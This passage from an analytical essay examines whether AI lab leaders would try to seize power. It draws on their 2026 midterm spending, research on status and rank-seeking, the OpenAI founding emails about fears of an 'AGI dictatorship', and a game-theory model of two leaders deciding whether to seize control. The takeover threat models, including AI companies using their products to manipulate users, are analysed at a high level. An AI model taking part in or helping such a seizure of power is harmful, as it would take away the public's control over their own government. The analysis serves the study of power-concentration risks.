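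In May 2025, weeks after his side lost a costly race for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court, Musk said he would do "a lot less" political spending in future. He left the government at the end of that month and quarrelled publicly with Trump. Musk attacked the president's tax bill, Trump threatened to end his companies' government contracts, and on 5 June Tesla's shares fell by about 14 percent. In July Musk announced a new political party but did not follow through.

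The two men later reconciled, and Musk resumed his political donations on a larger scale. MPR News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that he gave more than $276 million between July and mid-October 2026. Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's total of $486 million for the whole election cycle, nearly $200 million more than he gave for 2024.

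According to Mesa (2026), in *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*, Musk had given $445.6 million by 14 October, including $216 million to America PAC, $168 million to the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, and $30 million to its House counterpart. He put more than $200 million into the Texas Senate race, in which the Republican Ken Paxton lost to the Democrat James Talarico. Democrats also won both houses of Congress. The setbacks have strained Musk's alliance with Trump, according to Porter (2026) in *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed*.

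Other rich people in technology and finance gave heavily, to both parties. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $116.4 million between them. On the Democratic side, George and Alexander Soros gave $103.4 million, Michael Bloomberg $84.8 million and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, $41.8 million. Hoffman put $16.5 million of that toward helping Talarico.

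The sums are enormous for politics but small relative to the donors' wealth. Musk's $486 million was about 0.05 percent of a fortune of roughly $1 trillion, which is like someone with $200,000 giving $97. People who wanted power in Gomez-Martinez and Herz's experiment gave up a far larger share for a trivial amount of it, so we cannot infer from the size of Musk's donations that he wants political influence very badly. We also cannot infer that he wants it only a little, since nobody offered him more influence for more money.

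### The AI industry's super PACs

AI companies and the people who run or finance them have funded two rival super PAC networks. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with around $100 million, supports light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Federal filings cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) show that Andreessen and Horowitz had each given it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had given another $25 million.

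Public First, founded a few months later as a counterweight, advocates stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit group linked to the network, in February 2026 and announced another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own to a super PAC. Like Musk's gifts, this was a tiny share of his wealth, probably about 0.01 percent or less. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

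Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections. A gift for one purpose frees other money for another, so the condition doesn't fully separate the company from election spending. Earle (2026) reports in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that Public First Action passed $3 million to a group supporting a candidate for Congress in New York.

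That candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI safety. In the Democratic primary in June 2026, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not clearly a defeat for AI safety policy.

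The networks became more cautious after that. Sledge found that they had put $50.7 million into the primaries, but that by late October only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

### The November 2026 results

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to a tracker by the technology writer Molly White. The table shows seven competitive contests in which the two networks or their close allies had spent money. Its figures come from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

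| Race | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | None listed | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None listed | Sam Forstag (D), after Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | None listed | Don Davis (D) |
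| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Jared Moskowitz (D) |
| Alabama 2nd District | None listed | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Colorado 8th District | None listed | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Pete Ricketts (R) |

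Leading the Future's side got the result it had paid for in one of four races, and Public First did in two of four. The candidates' party explains these results better than spending does. The Democrat won every race between a Democrat and a Republican, regardless of which network had spent more. Ricketts, the only Republican winner, ran against an independent.

Win rates over all races look better but are not very informative. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC could report winners in about 92 percent of its races because it mostly backed favourites. All 74 of its clear or likely favourites won, but only 10 of its 18 candidates in competitive races did. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats.

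Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same night. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. This suggests that a large fortune cannot reliably buy an election against a strong national swing. The money was not necessarily wasted, because a legislator may vote differently for fear of a well-funded opponent next time.

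### Posts in government and the armed forces

Musk was the only lab leader to run part of the federal government in these years, but other people from technology and investment took posts. Trump made the venture capitalist David Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He also picked billionaire investors as deputy defence secretary and as head of NASA, according to a Good Authority article published after the 2024 election. Jared Isaacman, his pick for NASA, was a SpaceX customer.

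In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. Their job was to advise part time on technology. None was the chief executive of a frontier AI company. In 2026 OpenAI hired former Army secretary Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned from the Pentagon, according to Fortune.

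On 4 October 2026 Trump announced an AI task force, which he called the Super Intelligence Force. It is headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will reach out to AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. Being consulted gives the companies much less influence than a seat on the task force would, but their leaders also have other access to the president. On 29 September Musk and Mark Zuckerberg stood beside Trump outside the West Wing after a meeting on AI.

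### Profit, policy or influence

Donors may be protecting their profits, promoting policies they believe in, or enjoying influence for its own sake. Only the third motive would make leaders want power regardless of what they could do with it.

Profit is the simplest explanation for political spending, and for some of it profit seems sufficient. Fortune reported that by early October 2026 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had spent $102 million to fight a proposed California tax on billionaires that could cost him $13 billion. That spending pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the tax by 0.8 percentage points. Brin may also think the tax is bad policy, but his spending can be explained without assuming that.

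Even so, the argument from wealth doesn't easily explain this example. Brin is worth more than $100 billion, so by premise 1 the $13 billion should make almost no difference to his life. His spending is easier to understand if, as in Carroll's model, people value wealth they will never use. A fortune large enough for a comfortable life therefore doesn't necessarily satisfy a desire to protect profits.

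A profit motive is also consistent with Leading the Future's spending, since a single light national rulebook would spare companies the cost of following many state ones. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the group's aim as blocking state rules and punishing the legislators who push them. The group's donors may sincerely believe that such rules would hold back a valuable technology, though people whose businesses would benefit from a policy can easily become convinced that it is right.

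Anthropic's case looks different, because the rules it supports would bind Anthropic too. But Earle quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, as saying, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." A company that already does expensive safety work loses less than others from a law requiring it. Some of the spending on both sides may also come from the leaders' distrust of one another rather than from greed or their views on regulation in general.

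To tell whether profit or belief motivates companies and donors, we need cases where the two would lead to different choices. If Anthropic kept supporting a rule that its rivals could comply with at lower cost, profit would be a poor explanation. A strict national standard would test the motives of Leading the Future's donors. If their real objection is to having many different state laws, they should prefer that standard to the current situation, but if they want to keep costs down, they should oppose it.

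Donors who persist with politics that damage their own businesses provide similar evidence, and Musk is the closest example. Tesla's deliveries fell by 13 percent in the first quarter of 2025, while he was in government and many potential buyers disliked his politics. His quarrel with Trump then put his companies' contracts at risk, and someone who cared only about profit would have kept quiet.

Still, the evidence is ambiguous. Tesla was also switching production to a new version of its best-selling car that quarter. Its shares had nearly doubled in the six weeks after the 2024 election, so supporting Trump may have looked like a good investment at the time. As the costs rose, Musk told investors in April that he would spend less time in government, as a businessman would, although the law limited him to 130 days a year anyway. The reason for the quarrel is also unclear, since Musk said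 that the tax bill would increase the deficit, while Trump said that Musk was upset about losing support for electric cars.

His giving in 2026 is harder to attribute to profit alone. SpaceX has large government contracts and benefits from a friendly Senate, but spending $200 million on one Texas seat was an expensive way to buy goodwill, and it gave the winning side a grievance against him. His public statements suggest he acted from conviction. He wrote that Talarico wanted to "legalize everyone to gain a permanent majority to end democracy in America". If he believed that, it would be enough to justify the expense.

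Influence for its own sake is the hardest motive to detect, since anyone who wants a policy also needs influence to get it. Bertrand Russell's distinction suggests checking whether a donor changes allies to pursue the same policies or changes policies to stay close to whoever has power. Both AI networks support politicians of both parties but have kept their positions on regulation, so they seem to be pursuing policy or profit. Musk says he voted for Joe Biden in 2020 and has since changed sides, though a change of mind would explain that equally well. He also broke with a sitting president, which would be odd if he mainly wanted to be close to power.

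How donors give is another clue to their motives. A donor who cares only about results should be happy to fund a competent organisation and let its staff decide how to use the money, while one who enjoys being in charge should prefer to have their own, much as founders keep voting control of their companies. Musk did both, giving nearly half of his contributions by mid-October to his own super PAC and much of the rest to committees run by other people. *Elon Musk goes big on 2026 elections, but not from center stage* (Lim, 2026) describes how he stayed in the background. That is slight evidence against a desire for attention, but it was also good tactics because Democrats were hoping to use him against their opponents.

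Musk's government job is the best evidence that he wanted direct influence. American billionaires rarely take such posts because they can get most of what they want by giving money. Musk had already given about $290 million, yet he took the job even though it took up considerable time. He may have been pursuing a policy goal because he thought nobody else would cut spending hard enough, but even then he would have wanted to carry out the policy himself.

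### From lawful influence to a seizure of power

Most of this spending paid for advertisements and canvassers, which voters were free to ignore. Using money to influence an election can be bad for democracy, but it is fundamentally different from overriding the result. Nearly everyone who wants a say in politics is content to get it lawfully, so a record of donations is very weak evidence that someone would try to seize power.

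Lawful influence also reduces what a lab leader would gain from seizing power. A leader who can meet the president, finance a campaign and help write the rules for AI already has much of the influence over AI that a ruler would have.

The midterms somewhat reduced the value of that influence by showing lab leaders and their investors that voters dislike data centres and that tens of millions of dollars will not necessarily change the outcome of a close race. Governments can also act against a company directly. In June 2026 the United States used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and lifted the restrictions only after the company added safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). A leader who concluded that lawful influence had stopped working would have more to gain from unlawful influence.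 Lab leaders seem far from that point, because their companies still have lobbyists and government contracts, another election is two years away, and Leading the Future alone ended the cycle with more than $20 million.

Musk took the defeat lightly, joking on X that his "election-interfering space lasers" had failed. A donor who accepts that voters decide elections would react this way, but so would one who could not change the result, as Davidson's argument about business leaders implies.

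## Status relative to rivals

All AI lab leaders can gain money and lawful influence at the same time, but one can rise in rank among them only if another falls. Rank is an example of what the economist Fred Hirsch, in his book *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), called positional goods, whose value depends on having more of them than others have. Donald Hirsch recalls in *Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on* that this definition included jobs and social relationships as well as things people buy. As the encyclopedia entry *positional economy* points out, not everyone can be president of the company, however productive an economy becomes. Fred Hirsch concluded in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his book, that no amount of growth can satisfy people's desires for distinction and leadership.

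Among six leaders, one can move up in rank only if another moves down. If all six became ten times as rich, their ranks would stay the same. The leader in first place might be content with it, so an individual can have enough status, but the other five will always rank lower. A rival's success can also push the top leader out of first place, though it doesn't take away a billionaire's houses or doctors.

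*Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that other people give someone. People give it to those who seem able and willing to help them reach their goals. It often comes with wealth, power or fame, but a person can have any of these without it.

| Good | What it is | How someone can have it without status |
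|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Money and property | Equally rich people don't respect someone more for the money |
| Power | Control over resources and punishments | Staff obey a boss who got the job through a relative, but don't respect the boss |
| Fame | Being widely known | Everyone has heard of a notorious criminal |
| Dominance | Rank gained through fear | People give way to a bully because they have to |

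Lab leaders' peers are mostly very rich too, so money alone should bring little status among them. Groups differ in what they respect. Anderson and colleagues mention a university research group in which status depended largely on technical skill and not at all on income. If the AI field is similar, respect goes to whoever builds the best system.

### How much people will give up to be ahead

In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey of staff and students at Harvard's School of Public Health. Respondents chose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first they would earn $50,000 a year and other people $25,000. In the second they would earn $100,000 and other people $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up $50,000 a year to earn more than other people.

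The share of people who choose the smaller income varies a good deal between surveys. In another survey, only 33 percent chose the smaller income of $50,000. When all the sums were four times as high, 48 percent chose the smaller income, as one would expect if position matters more to people who already have enough money. But according to the blog post *Mea Culpa*, Solnick and Hemenway found in 2005 that respondents' own incomes made no significant difference to their answers.

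Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, put a similar question to 1,552 people in Germany, who chose between having €3,000 a month while others got €2,000 and having €4,000 while others got €6,000. Of the respondents, 32.8 percent chose the lower income. People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose it, which suggests that the question measures concern about rank. The basic finding that a large minority would give up income to be ahead has therefore held up in a much bigger sample, though the original figure of one half looks high.

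All of these choices were hypothetical. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on how researchers design the survey, and that people's real decisions show that they care about what they can buy. But people may be reluctant to admit to vanity, which would make their answers understate how much they care about status.

Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, tried to get around that reluctance in a study of 4,934 Americans. They paid some participants for correctly predicting what most others would choose, assuming that people would project their own preferences onto others. The predictions implied that people would give up 0.164 percent of their income to lower their peers' average income by 1 percent, and 0.259 percent to make others believe they earned 1 percent more. Privately knowing that one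 is richer mattered at most about a fifth as much as being seen as richer. Participants who stated their own choices, without payment, preferred on average to seem poorer.

If the same rate applied to wealth, someone with $10 billion would pay about $26 million to seem $100 million richer. That might explain buying a yacht, but it is far too little to explain risking everything on a coup.

Anderson and colleagues reviewed a much wider range of research and concluded that the desire for status is fundamental. People's well-being, self-esteem and health appeared to depend on how much others respected them. They watched their standing closely and reacted strongly to threats to it, whatever their culture, age, gender or personality. Some psychologists leave status off their lists of basic motives. Wealth and power also predict well-being only weakly, but Anderson and colleagues argued that neither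 is the same as status. A motive can be universal and still be easy to satisfy, as hunger is, so the review doesn't show whether someone who is already highly respected would take large risks for more respect.

### Competition near the top

People seem to compete harder near the top of a ranking. Garcia, Tor and Gonzalez's *Ranks and rivals* found that rivals ranked second and third were more competitive than rivals ranked 202nd and 203rd, and less willing to maximise their joint gains. Garcia and Tor's follow-up, *Rankings, standards, and competition*, found that this happened only when people were overtaken in the ranking, not when they merely did worse at a task. Cut-offs can have a similar effect. Program on Negotiation's *Eyeing the Competition* gives the example of the companies in 500th and 501st place, only one of which makes the Fortune 500 list. If lab leaders behave the same way,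 those closest to the lead may be the least willing to make an agreement that would benefit them all.

Shechter and Hardisty (2020), in *Preferences for rank in competition*, measured how much people would risk for first place. Over 3,000 people in three studies imagined an anonymous contest with no prizes, such as walking the most steps in a month. Each chose between a guaranteed rank and a gamble that would put them either first or last, and the researchers changed the chance of coming first until both options seemed equally good. That chance was the value of the guaranteed rank, on a scale from 0 for last place to 1 for first.

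In the two main studies, 79 and 80 percent of participants valued moving from second to first more than moving from third to second. Someone with that preference would give up a guaranteed second place for an even chance of coming first or third.

An earlier experiment by Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues found no such effect. They put people in groups of six, gave each member a different sum of money at random, and then offered them gambles that could change their rank. People in the top two places gambled about as often as those in the middle. Shechter and Hardisty suggest that rank may matter more to people who have competed for it, as lab leaders have.

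This research has few independent replications. Shechter and Hardisty got similar results in all three of their own studies, and two of the original researchers wrote the follow-up to *Ranks and rivals*. Kuziemko's team also reported that people especially dislike being last, but Martinangeli and Windsteiger repeated that work and found no evidence of this.

### A gamble that wealth alone would not justify

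Robson (1992), in *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Private and Social Attitudes to Risk*, showed how concern about rank can make it rational to accept a bet that would be foolish for the money alone. He had set out the details in a working paper, *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Social and Private Attitudes to Risk* (1990). In a simple version of the model, a person with wealth w has utility:

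V(w) = u(w) + βF(w)

Here u(w) is the ordinary utility of wealth, with diminishing returns. F(w) is the share of the population that is poorer, and β (beta) is how much the person cares about rank. Whether the person likes or dislikes risk depends on the sign of the second derivative:

V″(w) = u″(w) + βf′(w)

The term u″(w) is always negative, which inclines people to refuse fair bets. The density f(w) measures how many people have wealth close to w. Where it rises with wealth, f′(w) is positive, so a win would move a person ahead of more people than an equal loss would put them behind. If that effect is strong enough, V″ is positive and the person will accept a fair bet.

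When applied to a whole country, the model implies that caring about rank makes the rich more cautious. The distribution of wealth usually has a single peak, with fewer people at each level above it, so a rich person who wins a bet overtakes fewer people than would overtake them if they lost. Robson finds that only people in the lower half of such a distribution might seek risk. But a lab leader may care about rank among a handful of rivals, where one success can be enough to reach first place.

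Suppose three founders have $150 billion, $100 billion and $30 billion. Each founder's utility is the logarithm of their wealth in billions, plus one unit for every rival they outrank. The middle founder can take a bet with even odds of winning or losing $60 billion.

| Result for the middle founder | Wealth | Utility of wealth | Rivals outranked | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines the bet | $100 billion | 4.61 | 1 | 5.61 |
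| Wins | $160 billion | 5.08 | 2 | 7.08 |
| Loses | $40 billion | 3.69 | 1 | 4.69 |

If the founder values only wealth, the bet is worth an average of 4.38 units, less than the 4.61 from declining, so the founder should refuse. Including rank raises the value of the bet to 5.88 and of declining to 5.61, so the founder should accept. The founder should take the bet if moving from second to first adds more than 0.45 units, the value of having about 56 percent more money.

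This depends on the founder staying in second place after a loss. If the poorest founder had $50 billion instead of $30 billion, losing would mean coming last. The bet would then be worth only 5.38, and the founder should refuse it unless first place carried a large premium, as it did for most of Shechter and Hardisty's participants. The richest founder should refuse the same bet in any case, because winning would not improve their rank and losing would put the middle founder first.

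Robson also shows that a nearly equal distribution of wealth is unstable when people care about rank, because even a small win moves someone ahead of many others. By the same logic, closely matched AI companies would have more reason to gamble than companies that are far apart. A gambler has no reason to consider the harm to those who fall in rank, so the risks rivals take can leave the group worse off.

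A seizure of power has much larger stakes than the founders' bet. In the earlier gamble for $100 trillion, adding one unit for first place lowers the break-even probability only from 56 to 53 percent. If the leader would also lose respect worth five units by failing, the break-even probability would rise to 62 percent. So a concern for rank strong enough to cause a reckless product launch might barely affect the decision to attempt a coup.

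### Rivalry among the leaders

The public record shows plenty of rivalry among lab leaders, but seldom a pure desire for status. In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that if humanity was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI began that December, and the email later became public in a lawsuit between the two men. It shows that Altman cared who came first, but his reason may have been distrust of Google rather than a desire for status.

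In February 2025, investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. Altman replied on X, formerly Twitter, that OpenAI would buy Twitter for $9.74 billion, a tenth as much. That August, Musk accused Apple of making it impossible for any AI company except OpenAI to reach first place in its App Store, and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI. Control of OpenAI and a high place in the App Store are both worth a lot of money, so Musk could have wanted them without caring about status. Altman's counter-offer is slightly better evidence of a concern for status, since it wasn't a serious business proposal and its obvious effect was to belittle Musk's company.

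Competition for status is also less fierce when rivals care about different rankings, because each can be first at something. Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Musk is far richer, but he can't buy that prize or take it away. If one leader were the first to build AI that surpasses human experts, rivals might find it harder to be first at something else, because that leader could go on to win in science, business and politics too.

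### Whether force can bring respect

Seizing power would make a leader more powerful than any rival, but status, as Anderson and colleagues define it, has to be freely given. Suppose half of a ruler's subjects sincerely admire the ruler and always applaud. If one in ten of the others also applauds out of politeness, about 91 percent of the applause is sincere. If everyone has to applaud, only 50 percent is, and the ruler learns nothing from hearing it. In a related argument, Hegel wrote in 1807 that a master gets no satisfying recognition from a slave because the master does not regard the slave as an equal.

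Lab leaders probably most value the respect of researchers and other founders, and a seizure of power would give those people good reason to withdraw it. Even a successful attempt could therefore lower a leader's status. Taking control secretly would not help a leader who wants to look successful. Bottan and colleagues' results suggest that people care much more about being seen to be ahead than about knowing that they are ahead.

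Some rulers win sincere admiration, especially from people who credit them with ending a crisis, and a ruler surrounded by flatterers may not notice its absence. A leader might also not need admiration. Many psychologists distinguish two routes to high rank: prestige, which comes from respect, and dominance, which comes from fear. *Dominance in humans*, a manuscript by Zeng and colleagues, describes how people who fear a dominant person give way in conflicts and hand over resources and the outward signs of status, though they resist when they can. On this view, a feared ruler has high rank even without being admired.

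Other researchers argue that coercion plays little or no part in how humans gain status. They may be right about ordinary groups, where people can leave a bully or join forces against one. A ruler whose AI systems did the work of soldiers and police would be much harder to escape or resist, so dominance could work better than it usually does.

It is unclear how common the desire for dominance is. Anderson and colleagues excluded studies of dominance from their review, so their conclusion that the desire for status is fundamental applies only to freely given respect. They add that few scholars, if any, have proposed a fundamental need to influence people through fear.

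For a leader who wants prestige, status is mostly a reason not to seize power, since the attempt would risk an excellent reputation and force can't supply prestige. A seizure could satisfy a leader who mainly wants to beat a particular rival, because it would put the rival below them whether or not the rival respected them. But overtaking the rival lawfully would bring both rank and respect, so even this leader has little reason to consider force until the race looks lost.

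## Fear that a rival will control AI

A leader who doesn't care about status may still want to beat a rival because they think that rival would be dangerous with very powerful AI. Fear and the desire for status lead to the same behaviour in an ordinary race, but not when someone proposes sharing control. A leader who wants status has to come first, whereas a frightened leader should be content if nobody can dominate, or if someone they trust wins.

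### Why wealth does not reduce the fear

The argument from wealth depends on a leader being able to keep their present position by doing nothing. If a rival might seize power, doing nothing is also risky, and a rich and contented person has more to lose than most people. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's fortune gave a hostile government something to take and did not protect him from it.

The earlier break-even formula can include this danger. Let q be the chance that a rival takes power and leaves the leader with $100,000, the same as after a failed attempt of their own. If the leader's own success would stop the rival, the break-even probability becomes:

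p* = (1 − q) × [u(W) − u(F)] / [u(S) − u(F)]

If q is 30 percent, the threshold in the $100 trillion example falls from 56 to 39 percent with logarithmic utility, and from 99.7 to 70 percent at η = 1.5. It falls because the leader would be gambling partly to keep what they already have. The proportional reduction is the same at every η, even when the value of extra money drops steeply. A 70 percent chance of success is still hard to get.

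A leader may also fear for other people. Someone who believes that a rival's AI would enslave or kill millions has a reason to act, however comfortable their own life is.

### OpenAI's founding correspondence

In a May 2015 email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded that the answer was almost definitely no. He went on to say he hoped someone other than Google would develop it first. Someone who believes AI cannot be stopped has a reason to get there first, even if they would prefer that nobody built it.

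Google bought Demis Hassabis's company, DeepMind, in 2014. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that in 2016 Elon Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

A year later Musk's co-founders had the same worry about him. Musk and his co-founders had agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to pay for computing power, and they were negotiating over who would control it. OpenAI (2024) published emails from the negotiation while Musk was suing it. By its account, he demanded a majority of the shares and to be chief executive, and said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

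In his own, milder email, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. He would eventually have 25 percent of the influence, which he called his minimum comfort level, and if everyone else on the board was truly against his side, "we should probably lose". Eight years later, he named a figure close to 25 percent for his share of Tesla's votes.

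On 20 September 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the co-founders, wrote to Musk and Altman under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They said that OpenAI existed to make the future good and "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create such a dictatorship, and therefore objected to any arrangement under which Musk "could become a dictator" if he wished. Musk had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they had concluded from the negotiation that absolute control mattered a great deal to him.

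They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why the CEO title mattered so much to him, whether AGI was truly his main motivation, and how it connected to his political goals. Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay. He left the board in early 2018 and started xAI in 2023.

These emails are better evidence of motive than anything the leaders say in public, because they were private and OpenAI had no product to sell at the time. OpenAI chose which ones to publish while it was the defendant in a lawsuit, but the message from Brockman and Sutskever is awkward for Altman too.

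They thought Musk might keep absolute control as the company approached AGI "despite current intent to the contrary", so their objection did not depend on his having bad intentions. Davidson doubts business leaders' present lack of interest in a takeover for a similar reason. A promise does little to calm this kind of fear, because the person making it may mean it now and change their mind later.

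Musk's lawsuit accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of abandoning the mission to benefit humanity. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury in Oakland took two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to DW. She suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, Fortune (2026) reports. Musk said he would appeal anyway. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) notes that the jurors decided only whether Musk had sued in time, so the verdict did not settle whether anyone betrayed the mission.

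### The leaders' distrust of one another

The quarrels continued after Musk left. According to NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026), the billionaires behind AI have been fighting about its dangers for a decade or more. The journalist Kevin Roose wrote a book about their relationships, *The AGI Chronicles* (2026), which VandeHei condensed into portraits of three leaders in *How to think about the AI gods* (2026).

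Dario Amodei used to give every new Anthropic employee a history of the atomic bomb, and he has likened himself to the physicist Leo Szilard. Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction and urged his colleagues to keep it secret. He later drafted the letter from Albert Einstein that led to the American bomb project, because he thought the alternative was losing to Nazi Germany. VandeHei describes Amodei as believing he must reach powerful AI before the reckless do, but says it is unclear whether "the reckless" means China or Altman, whom Amodei deeply distrusts.

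Szilard's example is partly reassuring because he took his fear to an elected government and never tried to gain power himself. But Germany turned out to be nowhere near a bomb, the American project continued after Germany's defeat, and Szilard failed to prevent the bomb's use on Japan. A race that begins with fear of one rival can continue after that fear is gone, and the people who start it may have no say in how it ends.

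Altman's former colleagues complain that he tells different people different things, so they cannot tell what he wants. That alone could make rivals fear him, because they cannot rule out the worst. Hassabis, whom OpenAI's founders feared as a possible dictator, had expected modern AI to be developed by a laboratory that scientists and global leaders governed, and shown to the public only after the laboratory had solved the big problems. If that is accurate, he was hoping for shared oversight. Still, a single laboratory working in private would alarm outsiders whatever its founder intended.

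In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) reads the same book as evidence about motives in general. He reports that Amodei, Altman and Musk each believe the others cannot be trusted with extremely powerful AI. He thinks it is too cynical to say they compete for money, since each already has plenty. In his view, each sincerely believes the world would be best served if his own company won. Cowen considers them selfish about power, but thinks they see their own good and the world's as closely correlated. By power he means the ability to achieve things before others do, without implying coercion. His evidence is that spending on computing power has intensified despite talk of a pause. But a company that wanted only profit might spend just as much, so the spending does not show that power is the motive.

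In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) offers better evidence that the leaders are sincere. He points out that they were warning about AI before their companies existed, and that many were doing so before they worked in the field. This is stronger evidence that they fear the technology than that they fear one another, but the two fears are connected, since a person who thinks AI could be catastrophic will care a great deal about who builds it.

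Cowen is not alarmed. He sees "a lot of competition and a lot of ego", as in any market but with higher stakes than usual, and would like all the leading companies to finish roughly tied. He acknowledges that someone who thought these people could act without much constraint might reach a more pessimistic conclusion. So he disagrees with Davidson mostly about what a leader could get away with, and concedes a good deal about motive. He says leaders believe that who gets AI is the most important thing, and if they do, a comfortable life will not persuade them to let the wrong person have it.

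### What leaders say about control by a few

Several leaders have warned publicly that AI could give too much power to too few people. In an August 2026 interview, Altman worried that a handful of companies or people might control AI and leave everyone else without a say. He also thought fear of losing control of AI could lead to this, because frightened people "feel a need to protect the world" and become willing to trade liberty for safety (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*).

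Wheatley takes this as a veiled reference to Amodei, and it probably was. Altman's point is good, but it applies to him too. He helped found OpenAI because he feared what another company would do, and its most powerful models remain closed.

Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI, which he said had happened almost by accident (quoted in Angelo (2026), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). A month earlier, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had listed who might use AI to seize power, in order of severity: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies themselves. He admits that including AI companies is awkward for the head of one.

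Amodei writes that AI companies have the data centres, the best models and the most expertise, and that some have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. In his view, they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or at least very suspicious, but they could use their products to brainwash their users. He concludes that ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be adequate and that AI companies "should be carefully watched".

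Amodei's later essays are mostly about slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) opens with the risks of cyberattacks, bioterrorism, economic disruption and losing control of AI. That opening list does not include a company's seizure of power. Fear of a rival appears in the essay as the concern that authoritarian powers will have AI if careful companies don't build it.

These statements show that the leaders understand the danger of someone seizing power, and that each tends to think most of it comes from others. They cannot show what a leader would do with the chance to take power, because someone who planned to seize it would also have good reason to warn about others doing so.

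### Two leaders who would rather nobody seized power

Fear can cause a seizure of power that nobody wants. Suppose two leaders each have AI capable of taking over a country. Each must decide whether to attempt a seizure ("move") or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. Both would most like nobody to seize power, but each would rather rule than be ruled by the other. Each cell in the table gives the first leader's payoff, then the second's.

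| | Second leader holds back | Second leader moves |
|---|---|---|
| **First leader holds back** | 100, 100 | 0, 80 |
| **First leader moves** | 80, 0 | 30, 30 |

Ruling is worth only 80 because both leaders dislike what they would have to do to gain power. If both try to seize it, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 40 on average, and the struggle lowers each leader's payoff by 10.

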